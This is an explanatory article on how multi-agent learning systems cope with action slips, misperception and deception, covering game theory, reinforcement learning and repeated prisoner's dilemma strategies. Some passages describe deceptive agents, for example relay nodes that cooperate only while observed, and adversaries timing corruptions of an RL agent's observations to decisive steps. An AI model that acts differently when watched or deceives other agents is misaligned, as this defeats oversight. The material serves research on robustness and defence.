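# Robustness of multi-agent learning systems to noise, perception errors and deception

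## Learning agents, games, and three kinds of disturbance

A multi-agent learning system is a group of programs that act in a shared environment and adjust their behaviour based on the results. Examples include pricing algorithms on the same online marketplace, drones flying in formation, and language models that send each other reports. Each program, called an agent, receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that turns observations into actions. Designers mostly train and analyse agents on the assumption that actions are carried out as chosen, observations are correct, and messages are honest. Outside the simulator, motors slip, sensors misread, and some agents benefit when others believe something false. How robust a system is depends on the kind of disturbance and on how one measures robustness, and defining either exactly takes a little game theory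 and learning theory.

### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. For example, an attacker picks one of two equally valuable servers to attack, and a defender picks one to guard. The defender gains if they pick the same server, and otherwise the attacker gains. In a repeated game, the same players play multiple rounds, and a policy can choose each action based on what the player saw earlier. The best-known policy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action.

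A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Write $U_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, $p_i$ for its policy and $p_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. The starred policies form an equilibrium if

$$U_i(p_i, p_{-i}^*) \le U_i(p_i^*, p_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $p_i$. In the server game both players toss a fair coin. Against a fair coin no other policy does better, so neither has a reason to move.

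A player that knows every payoff can try to compute an equilibrium before the first round. Attackers and defenders seldom know each other's payoffs, so Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2010), in *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors*, studied fictitious play, a learning procedure in which each player counts the opponent's past actions, treats the frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays a best response to them. Even with known payoffs, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in a one-shot game with two players, as Wang notes in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Computer scientists take this as strong evidence that no method is fast on all games.

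Wang aims for a weaker target, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Simple learners can approach this target by reducing their regret. A player's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned. If every player's average regret shrinks to zero, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. Actual learners can therefore behave differently from what equilibrium theory predicts, even without noise.

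### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy using numerical rewards, without being told the right action. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in a shared environment. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divides the methods into those that learn the value of actions and those that adjust the policy directly.

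Q-learning belongs to the first family. The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each a guess at the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After every step it computes a target $y$ from what it has just experienced and moves one entry part of the way there:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

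In this update, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $b$ is any action available in $s'$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, and the best value in the next state is 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is 10, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves to 5.5. In practice, a neural network often replaces the table.

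Policy-gradient methods replace the table with a function that outputs a probability for each action. This function is the policy, and its adjustable parameters $\psi$ are typically the weights of a neural network. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent plays an episode, adds up the discounted reward $G$ that followed each action, and shifts the parameters by $\alpha\gamma^t G\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)$. The gradient points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely, so actions with high returns gain probability relative to the rest.

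The proof that Q-learning converges covers a single agent that sees the full state. It doesn't cover several agents learning together, because each is part of the others' environment and keeps changing. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) observe in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-agent learners, that independent Q-learners nevertheless do well in a range of environments, but this empirical finding doesn't guarantee that they will do well in other environments.

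### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a team of traffic signals at several junctions, for example, the state is the position of every vehicle. Each signal observes only part of the state, such as the queue at its own junction, and chooses an action based on its own past observations and actions. The signals' joint action, together with chance, changes the state. Each signal then receives a new observation, and the team receives one shared reward, such as the negative of the total waiting time. The process is called decentralised because no controller pools the observations while the team acts.

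In symbols the model has nine parts:

- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, $\mathbb{S}$ the set of states, and $\mathbb{A}_i$ and $\mathbb{O}_i$ the actions and observations possible for agent $i$;
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the shared reward;
- $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ is the probability that the agents then receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$;
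- $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

A local policy $\pi_i(a_i|h_i)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after its own history $h_i$, and the joint policy $\pi$ is the set of all agents' local policies. Even toy problems have many joint policies. With two actions, two observations and four steps, each agent has 15 possible observation histories, so it has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ deterministic policies, and two agents have more than a billion deterministic joint policies.

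All agents in a Dec-POMDP receive the same reward, so none gains by misleading another. Deception can arise only if the agents have separate rewards, which makes the model what Amato calls a partially observable stochastic game, or if one of them is faulty or controlled by an intruder.

### One action, from intention to report

Implementation noise occurs when an agent's executed action differs by chance from the intended one. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) illustrates such errors with nodes that relay packets for one another. A node's policy may select "forward", but interference can stop the packet, so the node fails to cooperate. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) names a lack of resources as another cause. In its model only cooperation can fail, so an intended cooperation succeeds with probability $1-\mu_e$,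 where $\mu_e$ is the error rate, and an intended defection always succeeds.

Next, a neighbour listens to the channel to check whether the packet went out. If it mishears by chance, it makes a perception error. Finally, the neighbour tells a third node what it observed. If it competes for bandwidth, it may report a refusal that never happened. This is deception, in which an agent chooses what another sees or hears to make it believe something false, to the deceiver's advantage. A node could also deceive before the report, by forwarding packets only while a neighbour is listening.

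Where a disturbance enters the model matters for the mathematics. Implementation noise enters between a policy $\pi_i$ and the transition function $T$, and perception error enters through the observation function $O$. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) insert action and observation disturbances at these points in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a large study of cooperative teams. Chance errors of this kind can be fixed features of the environment, but a deceiver's feints and messages come from another agent's policy $\pi_j$, which can change.

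Chance errors at known rates are easy to combine. Let the node have two actions, forward and drop. In 5% of rounds a slip turns one into the other, and independently the observer misreads the executed action 5% of the time. The observer sees something other than the intended action when exactly one error occurs:

$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

That is 9.5%. In another 0.25% of rounds both errors occur and cancel, and the observer sees the intended action by luck. Nguyen and colleagues write each kind of error as a matrix whose entries give the chance that one action turns into another. Multiplying the two matrices gives the same figure:

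$$\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.905&0.095\\0.095&0.905\end{pmatrix}$$

An observer that knows the error rates can also calculate the true frequency of an action from the observed one. If the policy selects "forward" 80% of the time, the observer will count "forward" $0.8 \times 0.905 + 0.2 \times 0.095 = 74.3\%$ of the time, and can recover the true figure as $(0.743 - 0.095)/0.81 = 0.8$. Nguyen and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions and in a continuous-time approximation, fictitious play with correctly estimated observation errors settles at the equilibrium of the error-free game when there are two players with two actions each.

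This corrects long-run frequencies but doesn't identify which observations were wrong, and in a repeated game one wrong observation can set off retaliation. Small errors can also change what a learner learns. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) studies a Q-learner playing against Grim, a policy that stops cooperating once cooperation has broken down. When Grim made no errors, the learner also ended up playing Grim, whether its discount factor was 0.9 or 0.2. When Grim took the wrong action 1% of the time, the learner with discount factor 0.2 ended up always defecting instead. Grim's errors let cooperation resume after a breakdown, so the learner updated its estimates for the cooperative state often enough to get them right.

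### Why deception has no fixed error rate

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about a proposition if $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision, $T$ has a false belief about the proposition, and $S$ does not share that belief. The paper's example is a signalling game in which one agent is either weak or strong, and another wants to attack it only if it is weak. If the first agent always signals strength, its signal is false exactly when it is weak. An error rate averaged over both cases would understate how often the signal is false when the attacker wants to attack. Counting false statements would also miss some deception, since *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes hiding information and speaking in ways that invite a wrong belief.

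An adversary can do more damage by choosing when to attack. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes an adversary that can corrupt at most $\Gamma$ of the $L$ observations in an episode, with $\Gamma$ far smaller than $L$, and that chooses the steps and corruptions to minimize the victim's expected reward. Solving this optimization problem exactly takes too much computation, so attackers use rules of thumb. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, lists attacks that occur only when the victim's estimated value passes a threshold, or when its policy most strongly prefers one action. Suppose 20 steps out of 1,000 decide the outcome. Random errors at a rate of 5% corrupt 50 steps, of which one is decisive on average, while an adversary that corrupts 50 steps can hit all 20 decisive ones.

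The deceiver also responds to defences. Success depends on avoiding detection, as *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) stresses, so the best lie depends on the detector. If an observer discounts reports at an assumed rate of lying, the liar has a reason to change that rate, and there is then no stable matrix to invert. According to Standen and colleagues, adversarial training in deep reinforcement learning protects against the attack used in training but does not generalise to others.

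### Measuring robustness and resilience

The score of a joint policy is its expected discounted reward. Write $V_u(\pi, s)$ for the score of policy $\pi$ when it starts in state $s$ and disturbance $u$ lasts throughout, and $V_0(\pi, s)$ for its score from $s$ without any disturbance. To measure robustness one first fixes an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the disturbances against which to train or test. Li and colleagues average over it:

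$$J^{\text{average}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_0}\,V_u(\pi, s)$$

In words: draw a disturbance $u$, draw a starting state $s$ from its usual distribution $\rho_0$, run the policy while the disturbance lasts, and average the discounted reward. Worst-case robustness replaces the average over disturbances with a minimum:

$$J^{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_0}\,V_u(\pi, s)$$

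Wang gives each player its own uncertainty set of transition probabilities, so the worst case can differ between players. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a state worth 0. If a player's set allows the 0.9 to fall by up to 0.05, the action's worst-case value for that player is 0.85.

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, proved that their robust value is a lower bound on what the team can achieve, provided that the real environment lies inside the set of environments considered. They also showed by counterexample that the obvious approach of preparing each agent for its own worst case can fail. The environment that is worst for one agent may not be worst for the team, and the agents' separately cautious actions may then not work well together.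 They instead prepare all agents for one shared worst case.

Resilience concerns what happens after the disturbance has ended. In Li and colleagues' definition the episode restarts from a state $s$ into which disturbance $u$ has pushed the system, and runs on undisturbed:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_u}\,V_0(\pi, s)$$

Here $\rho_u$ is the distribution of such disturbed states. The meanings of robustness and resilience vary between fields. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), on multi-robot systems, associates robustness with withstanding adversity without structural change, and resilience with what robots can do by interacting. The formula also combines the depth of a failure and the speed of recovery into one number. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) measures degradation time and restoration time separately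 for agents that manage congestion on a power grid. In one episode, an agent recovered from a deep drop in about 20 steps, but then took about 200 to get close to normal after a shallower one.

Two quadrotor tasks from Li and colleagues show that the properties come apart. In the first, two quadrotors fly to different goals while an adversary adds small errors to their observations. They reach roughly the right area but cannot hold position. Once the errors stop, they fly to their goals without trouble: resilience without robustness. In the second, the quadrotors share a goal, and the experimenters add more and larger obstacles. The pair still arrives, with minor collisions. Restarted near the goal with the disturbance gone, one quadrotor accelerates too hard, overshoots and has to turn back, and both struggle to settle: robustness without resilience. Li and colleagues attribute this to starts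 so near the goal, where the policy needs subtly different responses and fails to make them. (Their appendix prints the headings of the two cases the wrong way round.)

### The usual idealisations

Models and training set-ups commonly rest on some or all of five assumptions.

- Known payoffs. Wang's algorithm, for instance, has the full reward table from the start and samples only how the state changes.
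- Correct observations. The basic repeated game in *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* takes everything that players see, directly or indirectly, to be true.
- Independent errors. The correction by inverse matrix needs error rates that hold steady and errors that do not depend on earlier ones. A jammed channel or a dirty lens produces errors in runs.
- Fixed opponents. The convergence proof for Q-learning has no other learners in it, and fictitious play reads an opponent's past frequencies as its present policy.
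- Honest messages. Methods that let agents pool all their information while acting assume, in Amato's description, fast, free and perfect communication, which leaves no room for a sender that lies.

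## The repeated prisoner's dilemma when actions slip

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so in a single round mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would earn more by cooperating. In a repeated game, the prospect of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. But a player who punishes defection also punishes accidental defection, and the opponent may then retaliate.

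Game theorists write the four payoffs as $T = 5$ (the temptation to defect), $R = 3$ (the reward for mutual cooperation), $P = 1$ (the punishment for mutual defection) and $S = 0$ (the sucker's payoff).

### How tit-for-tat spreads an error

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and in round 2 A intends to cooperate but defects by accident.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
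| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | D (slip) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation, and the two then take turns defecting until another slip. Each now averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. If the player who was about to defect slips, both cooperate again. If the player who was about to cooperate slips, both defect until yet another slip.

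Over a long game, these players cooperate exactly half the time, however rare the errors are. To see why, let each action flip with probability $\varepsilon$. A's action in round 2 is a copy of B's in round 1, B's action in round 3 is a copy of A's in round 2, and so on. The game therefore consists of two separate chains of copies, and every link in a chain has the same chance of an error. The probability that a player cooperates in round $k$ is

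$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2\varepsilon)^k,$$

which tends to one half for any error rate strictly between 0 and 1. Because the two chains are independent, the four outcomes become equally common, and the average payoff is $(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25$. Two players tossing fair coins would do just as well.

The error rate only affects how fast cooperation falls. With 1% errors, cooperation falls to 75% by round 34 and 57% by round 100. With 0.1% errors, it takes about 350 rounds to reach 75%. Perception errors have the same effect as slips here, since a player who misreads an action also copies it wrongly.

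### Generosity

The oldest fix is to forgive some defections. *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) traces the idea to Molander, who in 1985 proposed mixing tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperation. The resulting policy, generous tit-for-tat, always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability $q$ after the opponent defects.

A higher $q$ ends retaliation sooner but makes exploitation more attractive. Ignore errors for a moment and consider an opponent of this policy. What the generous player does next depends only on the opponent's last action, so the opponent has three routines worth comparing:

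- Always cooperating earns 3 per round.
- Always defecting earns $5q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 4q$.
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 in the rounds when it defects, because the generous player has just seen it cooperate, and $3q$ on average in the other rounds. That makes $(5 + 3q)/2$ per round.

Always defecting beats cooperating once $q$ exceeds 1/2, and alternating beats it once $q$ exceeds 1/3. The most a player can safely forgive is therefore 1/3. For general payoffs the limit is

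$$q = \min\left(1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S},\; \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right).$$

Now bring the errors back, at 1%. After a cooperation, a generous player cooperates with probability 0.99. After a defection, it intends to cooperate a third of the time, so allowing for slips it actually cooperates with probability $\tfrac13 \times 0.99 + \tfrac23 \times 0.01 \approx 0.337$. If $x$ is the long-run rate of cooperation between two such players, then

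$$x = 0.99x + 0.337(1-x), \qquad x = \frac{0.337}{0.347} \approx 0.97.$$

The average payoff is about 2.97. A slip still sets off an echo, but each defection in the echo produces the next one with a probability of only 2/3, so a slip leads to about three defections, including itself. At a 10% error rate, the same calculation gives 79% cooperation, compared with 50% for tit-for-tat.

### Contrition

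A player using contrite tit-for-tat accepts punishment for its own slips. It tracks whether each player is in good standing, as both are at the start. A player loses good standing by defecting when the policy prescribes cooperation, and regains it by cooperating. The policy prescribes defection only when the player using it is in good standing and its opponent is not.

Under this rule, A loses its good standing when it defects by accident, as in the earlier example. In the next round, B defects, which the rule allows, so B keeps its standing. A cooperates in that same round and regains its own. Both cooperate in the round after that. Because the slip causes only one retaliation, two contrite players cooperate about 98% of the time at a 1% error rate. An opponent that always defects gains nothing from the contrition, because it never regains its standing.

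Contrition corrects for implementation noise but not perception errors, because it depends on both players keeping the same record of past moves. Suppose A cooperates but B misreads this as a defection. B retaliates and considers itself justified. A knows that it cooperated, so it sees B's defection as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. B then sees A's defection as unprovoked, and the two return to the alternating retaliation of tit-for-tat players.

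### Win-stay lose-shift

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its own last action after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0, rather than copying the opponent. It therefore cooperates only if both players chose the same action in the last round.

A earns 5 from its slip and keeps defecting, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation in the second round after the slip. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, writes this sequence as CD, DD, CC. If B instead defects because it misread an action, the consequences are the same, and cooperation returns two rounds later.

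The weakness of win-stay lose-shift is that it deters deliberate defection only if $T + P$ is less than $2R$. A player that defects against it receives $T$ in that round and $P$ in the next, then returns to mutual cooperation. With the standard payoffs, $5 + 1$ equals $3 + 3$, so the defector loses nothing, and it gains if it values later rewards even slightly less. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* derives the full condition for two learners that take turns optimising against each other. Besides the inequality, the discount factor must exceed $(T-R)/(R-P)$, which is impossible with the standard payoffs because the threshold equals 1. Its simulations therefore used payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0, for which the threshold is 2/3. A Q-learner facing win-stay lose-shift learned that same policy at a discount factor of 0.9, and learned to always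 defect at 0.2.

The table below compares the four policies. The last column gives what a permanent defector earns against each policy when nobody makes errors. Mutual cooperation would earn it 3.

| Policy | Cooperation with a copy of itself, 1% slips | After one misread action | Permanent defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | alternating retaliation | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, $q = 1/3$ | 97% | retaliation that soon dies out | 2.33 |
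| Contrite tit-for-tat | 98% | alternating retaliation | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | recovery after two rounds | 3 |

All these figures assume that the players move simultaneously. Neill studied a version in which they take turns, as in exchanges of favours, and found that the repairs do not work there. Two win-stay lose-shift players who take turns never recover from a slip but enter a cycle of six moves. Another policy, firm-but-fair, defects only after receiving the sucker's payoff. It recovers when players take turns, but falls into alternating retaliation when they move simultaneously. Neill found policies with longer memories, which he called Firm Pavlov, that recovered in the turn-taking game and also resisted permanent defectors. Whether a repair works can thus depend on the timing of moves, which a designer might not consider part of the strategy.

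### Noisy tournaments

An agent may meet many kinds of opponent, not only copies of itself. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose computer tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, reran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misperception, and tit-for-tat still came first. Au and Nau also cite a rerun of his second tournament with a 10% chance of misperception, in which tit-for-tat finished sixth of 21.

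In 1991, Jonathan Bendor and colleagues ran a tournament designed around noise. It had 13 strategies, according to the list of past tournaments in Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The strategies that did well were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

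*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the three repairs using tournaments, theory and simulations in which successful strategies became more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective among players that had not adapted to noise. This may be because a player that doesn't recognise its own slips needs a partner that will overlook them. Among players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without opening itself to exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. One possible reason is that, under the standard payoffs, a permanent defector does as well against it as a cooperator does (see the table above).

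### Telling slips from changes of strategy

Generous players forgive defections at random. To forgive slips but retaliate against deliberate defections, a player would need a way to tell them apart. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau built a program to do this, the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), and entered nine versions in a 2005 competition. They describe it in detail in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006).

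The competition had 165 entries and used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each action flipped with probability 10%. Players observed each other's executed actions but not which ones were accidental. According to Au and Nau, a player was not informed even when its own action flipped, so it would record a cooperation where its opponent saw a defection. Contrition as described above could not work under these rules, because it requires a player to detect its own slips.

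DBS looks for regularities in what the opponent does. It distinguishes four situations, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and starts by assuming that the opponent plays tit-for-tat. If the opponent responds to a situation in the same way several times running, DBS adopts a fixed rule, such as "after mutual cooperation, it cooperates". When the opponent then breaks the rule, DBS does the following:

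1. It keeps the rule for the time being and continues to choose its own actions as if the rule held.
2. It counts the violation. If the opponent follows the rule the next time the situation arises, DBS treats the violation as noise and resets the count to zero.
3. If the count passes a threshold, which was 4 in the best-performing version, DBS concludes that the opponent has changed its strategy and begins to learn new rules. Until it has them, it falls back on the old ones.

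DBS searches ahead through possible continuations of the game and picks the action with the highest expected total payoff, assuming that its model of the opponent stays correct.

Au and Nau decided against simply estimating how often the opponent cooperates in each situation and letting the errors average out, because even independent errors come in clusters. At a 10% error rate, a game of 200 rounds has an 84% chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds, a 16% chance of three in a row, and a 1.8% chance of four. Each program played 825 games, so it would encounter a run of four errors in about 15 of them. If an average gives recent rounds enough weight to reflect a change of strategy, such a run can shift it a lot, and DBS might then end a good partnership. DBS loses a few points by waiting when the opponent really has changed, but Au and Nau judged this a small loss compared with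 the difficulty of getting out of mutual defection.

The best version of DBS came third with an average of 408.0 points per game, and seven of the nine versions finished in the top ten. Tit-for-tat came 33rd, and tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, came 30th. The two programs ahead of DBS scored 433.8 and 414.1, but each was a "master" with a team of "slave" programs that helped it score. A slave would cooperate while its master defected, giving the master 5 points and itself nothing. The two teams averaged 379.9 and 351.7, below every version of DBS.

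DBS works because many of the opponents follow clear rules. It can infer less about an opponent that acts at random. An opponent that understood how DBS resets its count could also exploit it by defecting on purpose and then following its usual rule the next time, and DBS would treat each defection as noise. The competition tested DBS against accidents and against strategies written without knowledge of its threshold, which is a weaker test than playing against an adversary that has studied it.

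### Training with and without noise

Harper and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, repeating a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Some strategies, including DBS, were hand-written. Others came from evolutionary and particle-swarm algorithms, which repeatedly vary a strategy's parameters and keep the variants that score best against a pool of opponents. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and matches lasted 200 rounds.

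Without noise, trained strategies took the first 11 places and DBS came 12th. With 5% of actions flipped, DBS came first with 2.573 points per round. Two strategies trained with noise followed, a small neural network with 2.534 and a finite-state machine with 2.515. The best strategy trained without noise scored 2.410. The winner of the noise-free tournament, a lookup table based on the first and most recent moves, dropped out of the top 15.

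The same neural network design appears in versions trained with and without noise, so their scores can be compared directly. Training with noise lowered the design's score in the noise-free tournament from 2.912 to 2.864, but raised its score in the noisy one from 2.410 to 2.534. This looks worthwhile if noise is at all likely. But training with noise didn't help every design. A randomised lookup table trained this way scored only 2.371, behind several strategies trained without noise. Harper and colleagues suggest that such a table is too small to distinguish accidents from probing, apologies and retaliation.

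With its default settings, DBS did not win at 1% noise. It has a parameter for the expected noise level, but Harper and colleagues did not test it with that parameter set to the actual noise level. They therefore showed its advantage only at 5% noise and against one pool of opponents.

### What a Q-learner learns from an opponent that slips

Unlike the trained strategies, which stop learning before the tournament begins, a Q-learner keeps learning during play, so errors affect the experience it learns from. For example, when the learner mentioned earlier faced Grim, a 1% error rate in Grim's actions turned the learner into a permanent defector at a discount factor of 0.2, but not at 0.9.

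With the payoffs used in that experiment (6, 4, 1 and 0), it is possible to say what the learner ought to have learned. Defecting against an error-free Grim earns 6 once and 1 in every later round. For a player with discount factor $\gamma$, cooperation is better only if

$$\gamma > \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{2}{5}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 40 and defecting is worth 15. With a discount factor of 0.2, cooperating is worth 5.25 and defecting is worth 6.25. Defection was therefore the right choice for the impatient learner, and the error-free experiment produced the wrong one.

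The learner cooperated with an error-free Grim because it had too few chances to learn the value of defecting. Its estimates started at zero and its learning rate was 0.2. It could defect from mutual cooperation only once, because mutual cooperation never resumed. That one update raised its estimate for defecting from 0 to 1.2, far below the true value of 6.25, while every round of mutual cooperation pushed its estimate for cooperating towards 5. When Grim made occasional errors, the learner had many more chances to defect from mutual cooperation. It then correctly ranked defecting above cooperating and stopped cooperating.

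The patient learner shows that errors need not undermine cooperation when future payoffs carry enough weight, but even a patient learner doesn't end up with tit-for-tat. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat and has just seen the learner defect. If the learner also plays tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting, and each earns 5 and 0 in turn. If the learner simply cooperates, it suffers one retaliation and then earns 3 per round. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor above 2/3, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate unconditionally. Both players benefit for a while, but if the opponent then gets its turn to learn, its best reply to unconditional cooperation is to defect.

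### A population of learners

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, posted in October 2026, James Wolfe and Joshua Plotkin study a population of 2,500 agents that all play one another and then adjust their policies simultaneously. Each agent cooperates with probability $p$ after the other player cooperates and with probability $q$ after the other player defects. Written as $(p, q)$, tit-for-tat is $(1, 0)$ and always-defect is $(0, 0)$, while generous tit-for-tat has $p = 1$ and $q$ between 0 and 1. Both probabilities must stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to an implementation error of 0.1%.

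The payoffs are simpler than before. A player who cooperates loses $c$ and gives the other player $b$, where $b > c$. In the main simulations, $b = 1$ and $c = 1/2$.

The quantity that matters most is $r = p - q$, an agent's degree of reciprocity: how much more likely it is to cooperate after a cooperation than after a defection. Let agent 1 play agent 2, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their long-run rates of cooperation. Agent 2 cooperates at the rate $x_2 = q_2 + r_2 x_1$, so agent 1 earns

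$$\pi_1 = b x_2 - c x_1 = b q_2 + (b r_2 - c)\,x_1.$$

For each extra cooperation, agent 1 loses $c$ and gains $b r_2$. It therefore benefits from cooperating more if and only if the opponent's degree of reciprocity, $r_2$, is above $c/b$. With the payoffs used here, this threshold is 1/2. Agent 1 benefits from cooperating more against an opponent with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, but from cooperating less against one with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$.

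Agents learn by gradient ascent: they change $p$ and $q$ in the direction that raises their average payoff fastest. Written in terms of the rates above, the gradient for one pair is

$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial p_1} = \frac{(b r_2 - c)\,x_2}{1 - r_1 r_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial q_1} = \frac{(b r_2 - c)\,(1 - x_2)}{1 - r_1 r_2}.$$

Both components contain the factor $b r_2 - c$, so they always have the same sign. They differ in the factors $x_2$ and $1 - x_2$, which measure how often the opponent cooperates and how often it defects. An agent's response to cooperation matters only if its opponent sometimes cooperates. How far an agent moves along the gradient in one step depends on its learning rate. In one set of simulations every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, and in the other the rates varied from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average.

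#### Why equal rates end in defection and unequal rates do not

The agents start with random values of $p$ and $q$. Their average degree of reciprocity is zero, well below the threshold, so at first everyone gains by cooperating less, and both $p$ and $q$ fall.

If all learning rates are equal, the agents lose their reciprocity at about the same time. By the time forgiveness has vanished from the population, too little reciprocity remains to reward cooperation, and the population moves to always-defect. Each agent ends up with a payoff of about 0.0005 per round.

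If learning rates differ, the fast learners reach always-defect while the slow ones have barely moved. The slow learners' opponents now almost never cooperate, so $x_2$ is close to zero and $p$ barely changes. Against a population of pure defectors, $q$ falls 999 times as fast as $p$. The slow learners therefore stop forgiving but keep their high $p$, which leaves them close to tit-for-tat.

Such agents do well with one another. When two of them meet, $r_1 r_2$ is close to 1, so the denominator $1 - r_1 r_2$ is close to zero and their encounters contribute heavily to the gradient. They become still more reciprocal, which makes cooperation advantageous for the others. Eventually the average gradient points towards cooperation for the fast learners too. Once every agent's reciprocity is above the threshold, forgiveness also becomes beneficial, and $q$ rises until $r$ has fallen to $c/b$. The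 population then settles at generous tit-for-tat with $q$ close to $1 - c/b = 1/2$, the same value that the formula for safe forgiveness gives for these payoffs. Each agent earns about 0.499, against a maximum of 0.4995.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by swapping the learning rates midway. They let a population with unequal rates run until forgiveness had vanished, then gave every agent the same, sufficiently low rate. It still reached generous tit-for-tat. A population that switched from equal to unequal rates still ended in defection. The outcome depends on how much reciprocity survives the early collapse, and differences in learning rate matter because they preserve it. They also proved conditions on the surviving reciprocity under which a population must end in defection, or must move towards tit-for-tat as long as it stays unforgiving. Neither simulated population met these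 conditions when forgiveness vanished, but the one with equal rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900. The evidence that the other reaches cooperation comes from simulation.

#### Recovery after a shock

Generous tit-for-tat is an unstable equilibrium of this process. Every agent's reciprocity there is exactly at the threshold, so no agent gains or loses by changing. If the agents become slightly more forgiving, reciprocity drops below the threshold and every agent gains by cooperating less. Disturbing a single agent can be enough to move the population away from the equilibrium.

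Whether the population recovers also depends on the learning rates. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that after such a shift, a population with equal rates never returns. With unequal rates, the slow learners keep their high $p$ through the disturbance and bring the others back. In 500 simulations of each case, with random agents displaced by random amounts, every agent in the unequal-rate populations regained its high $p$, and none in the equal-rate populations did. In the terms used for robot teams, the unequal-rate population is resilient but not very robust, because a small shock disrupts cooperation, which then recovers.

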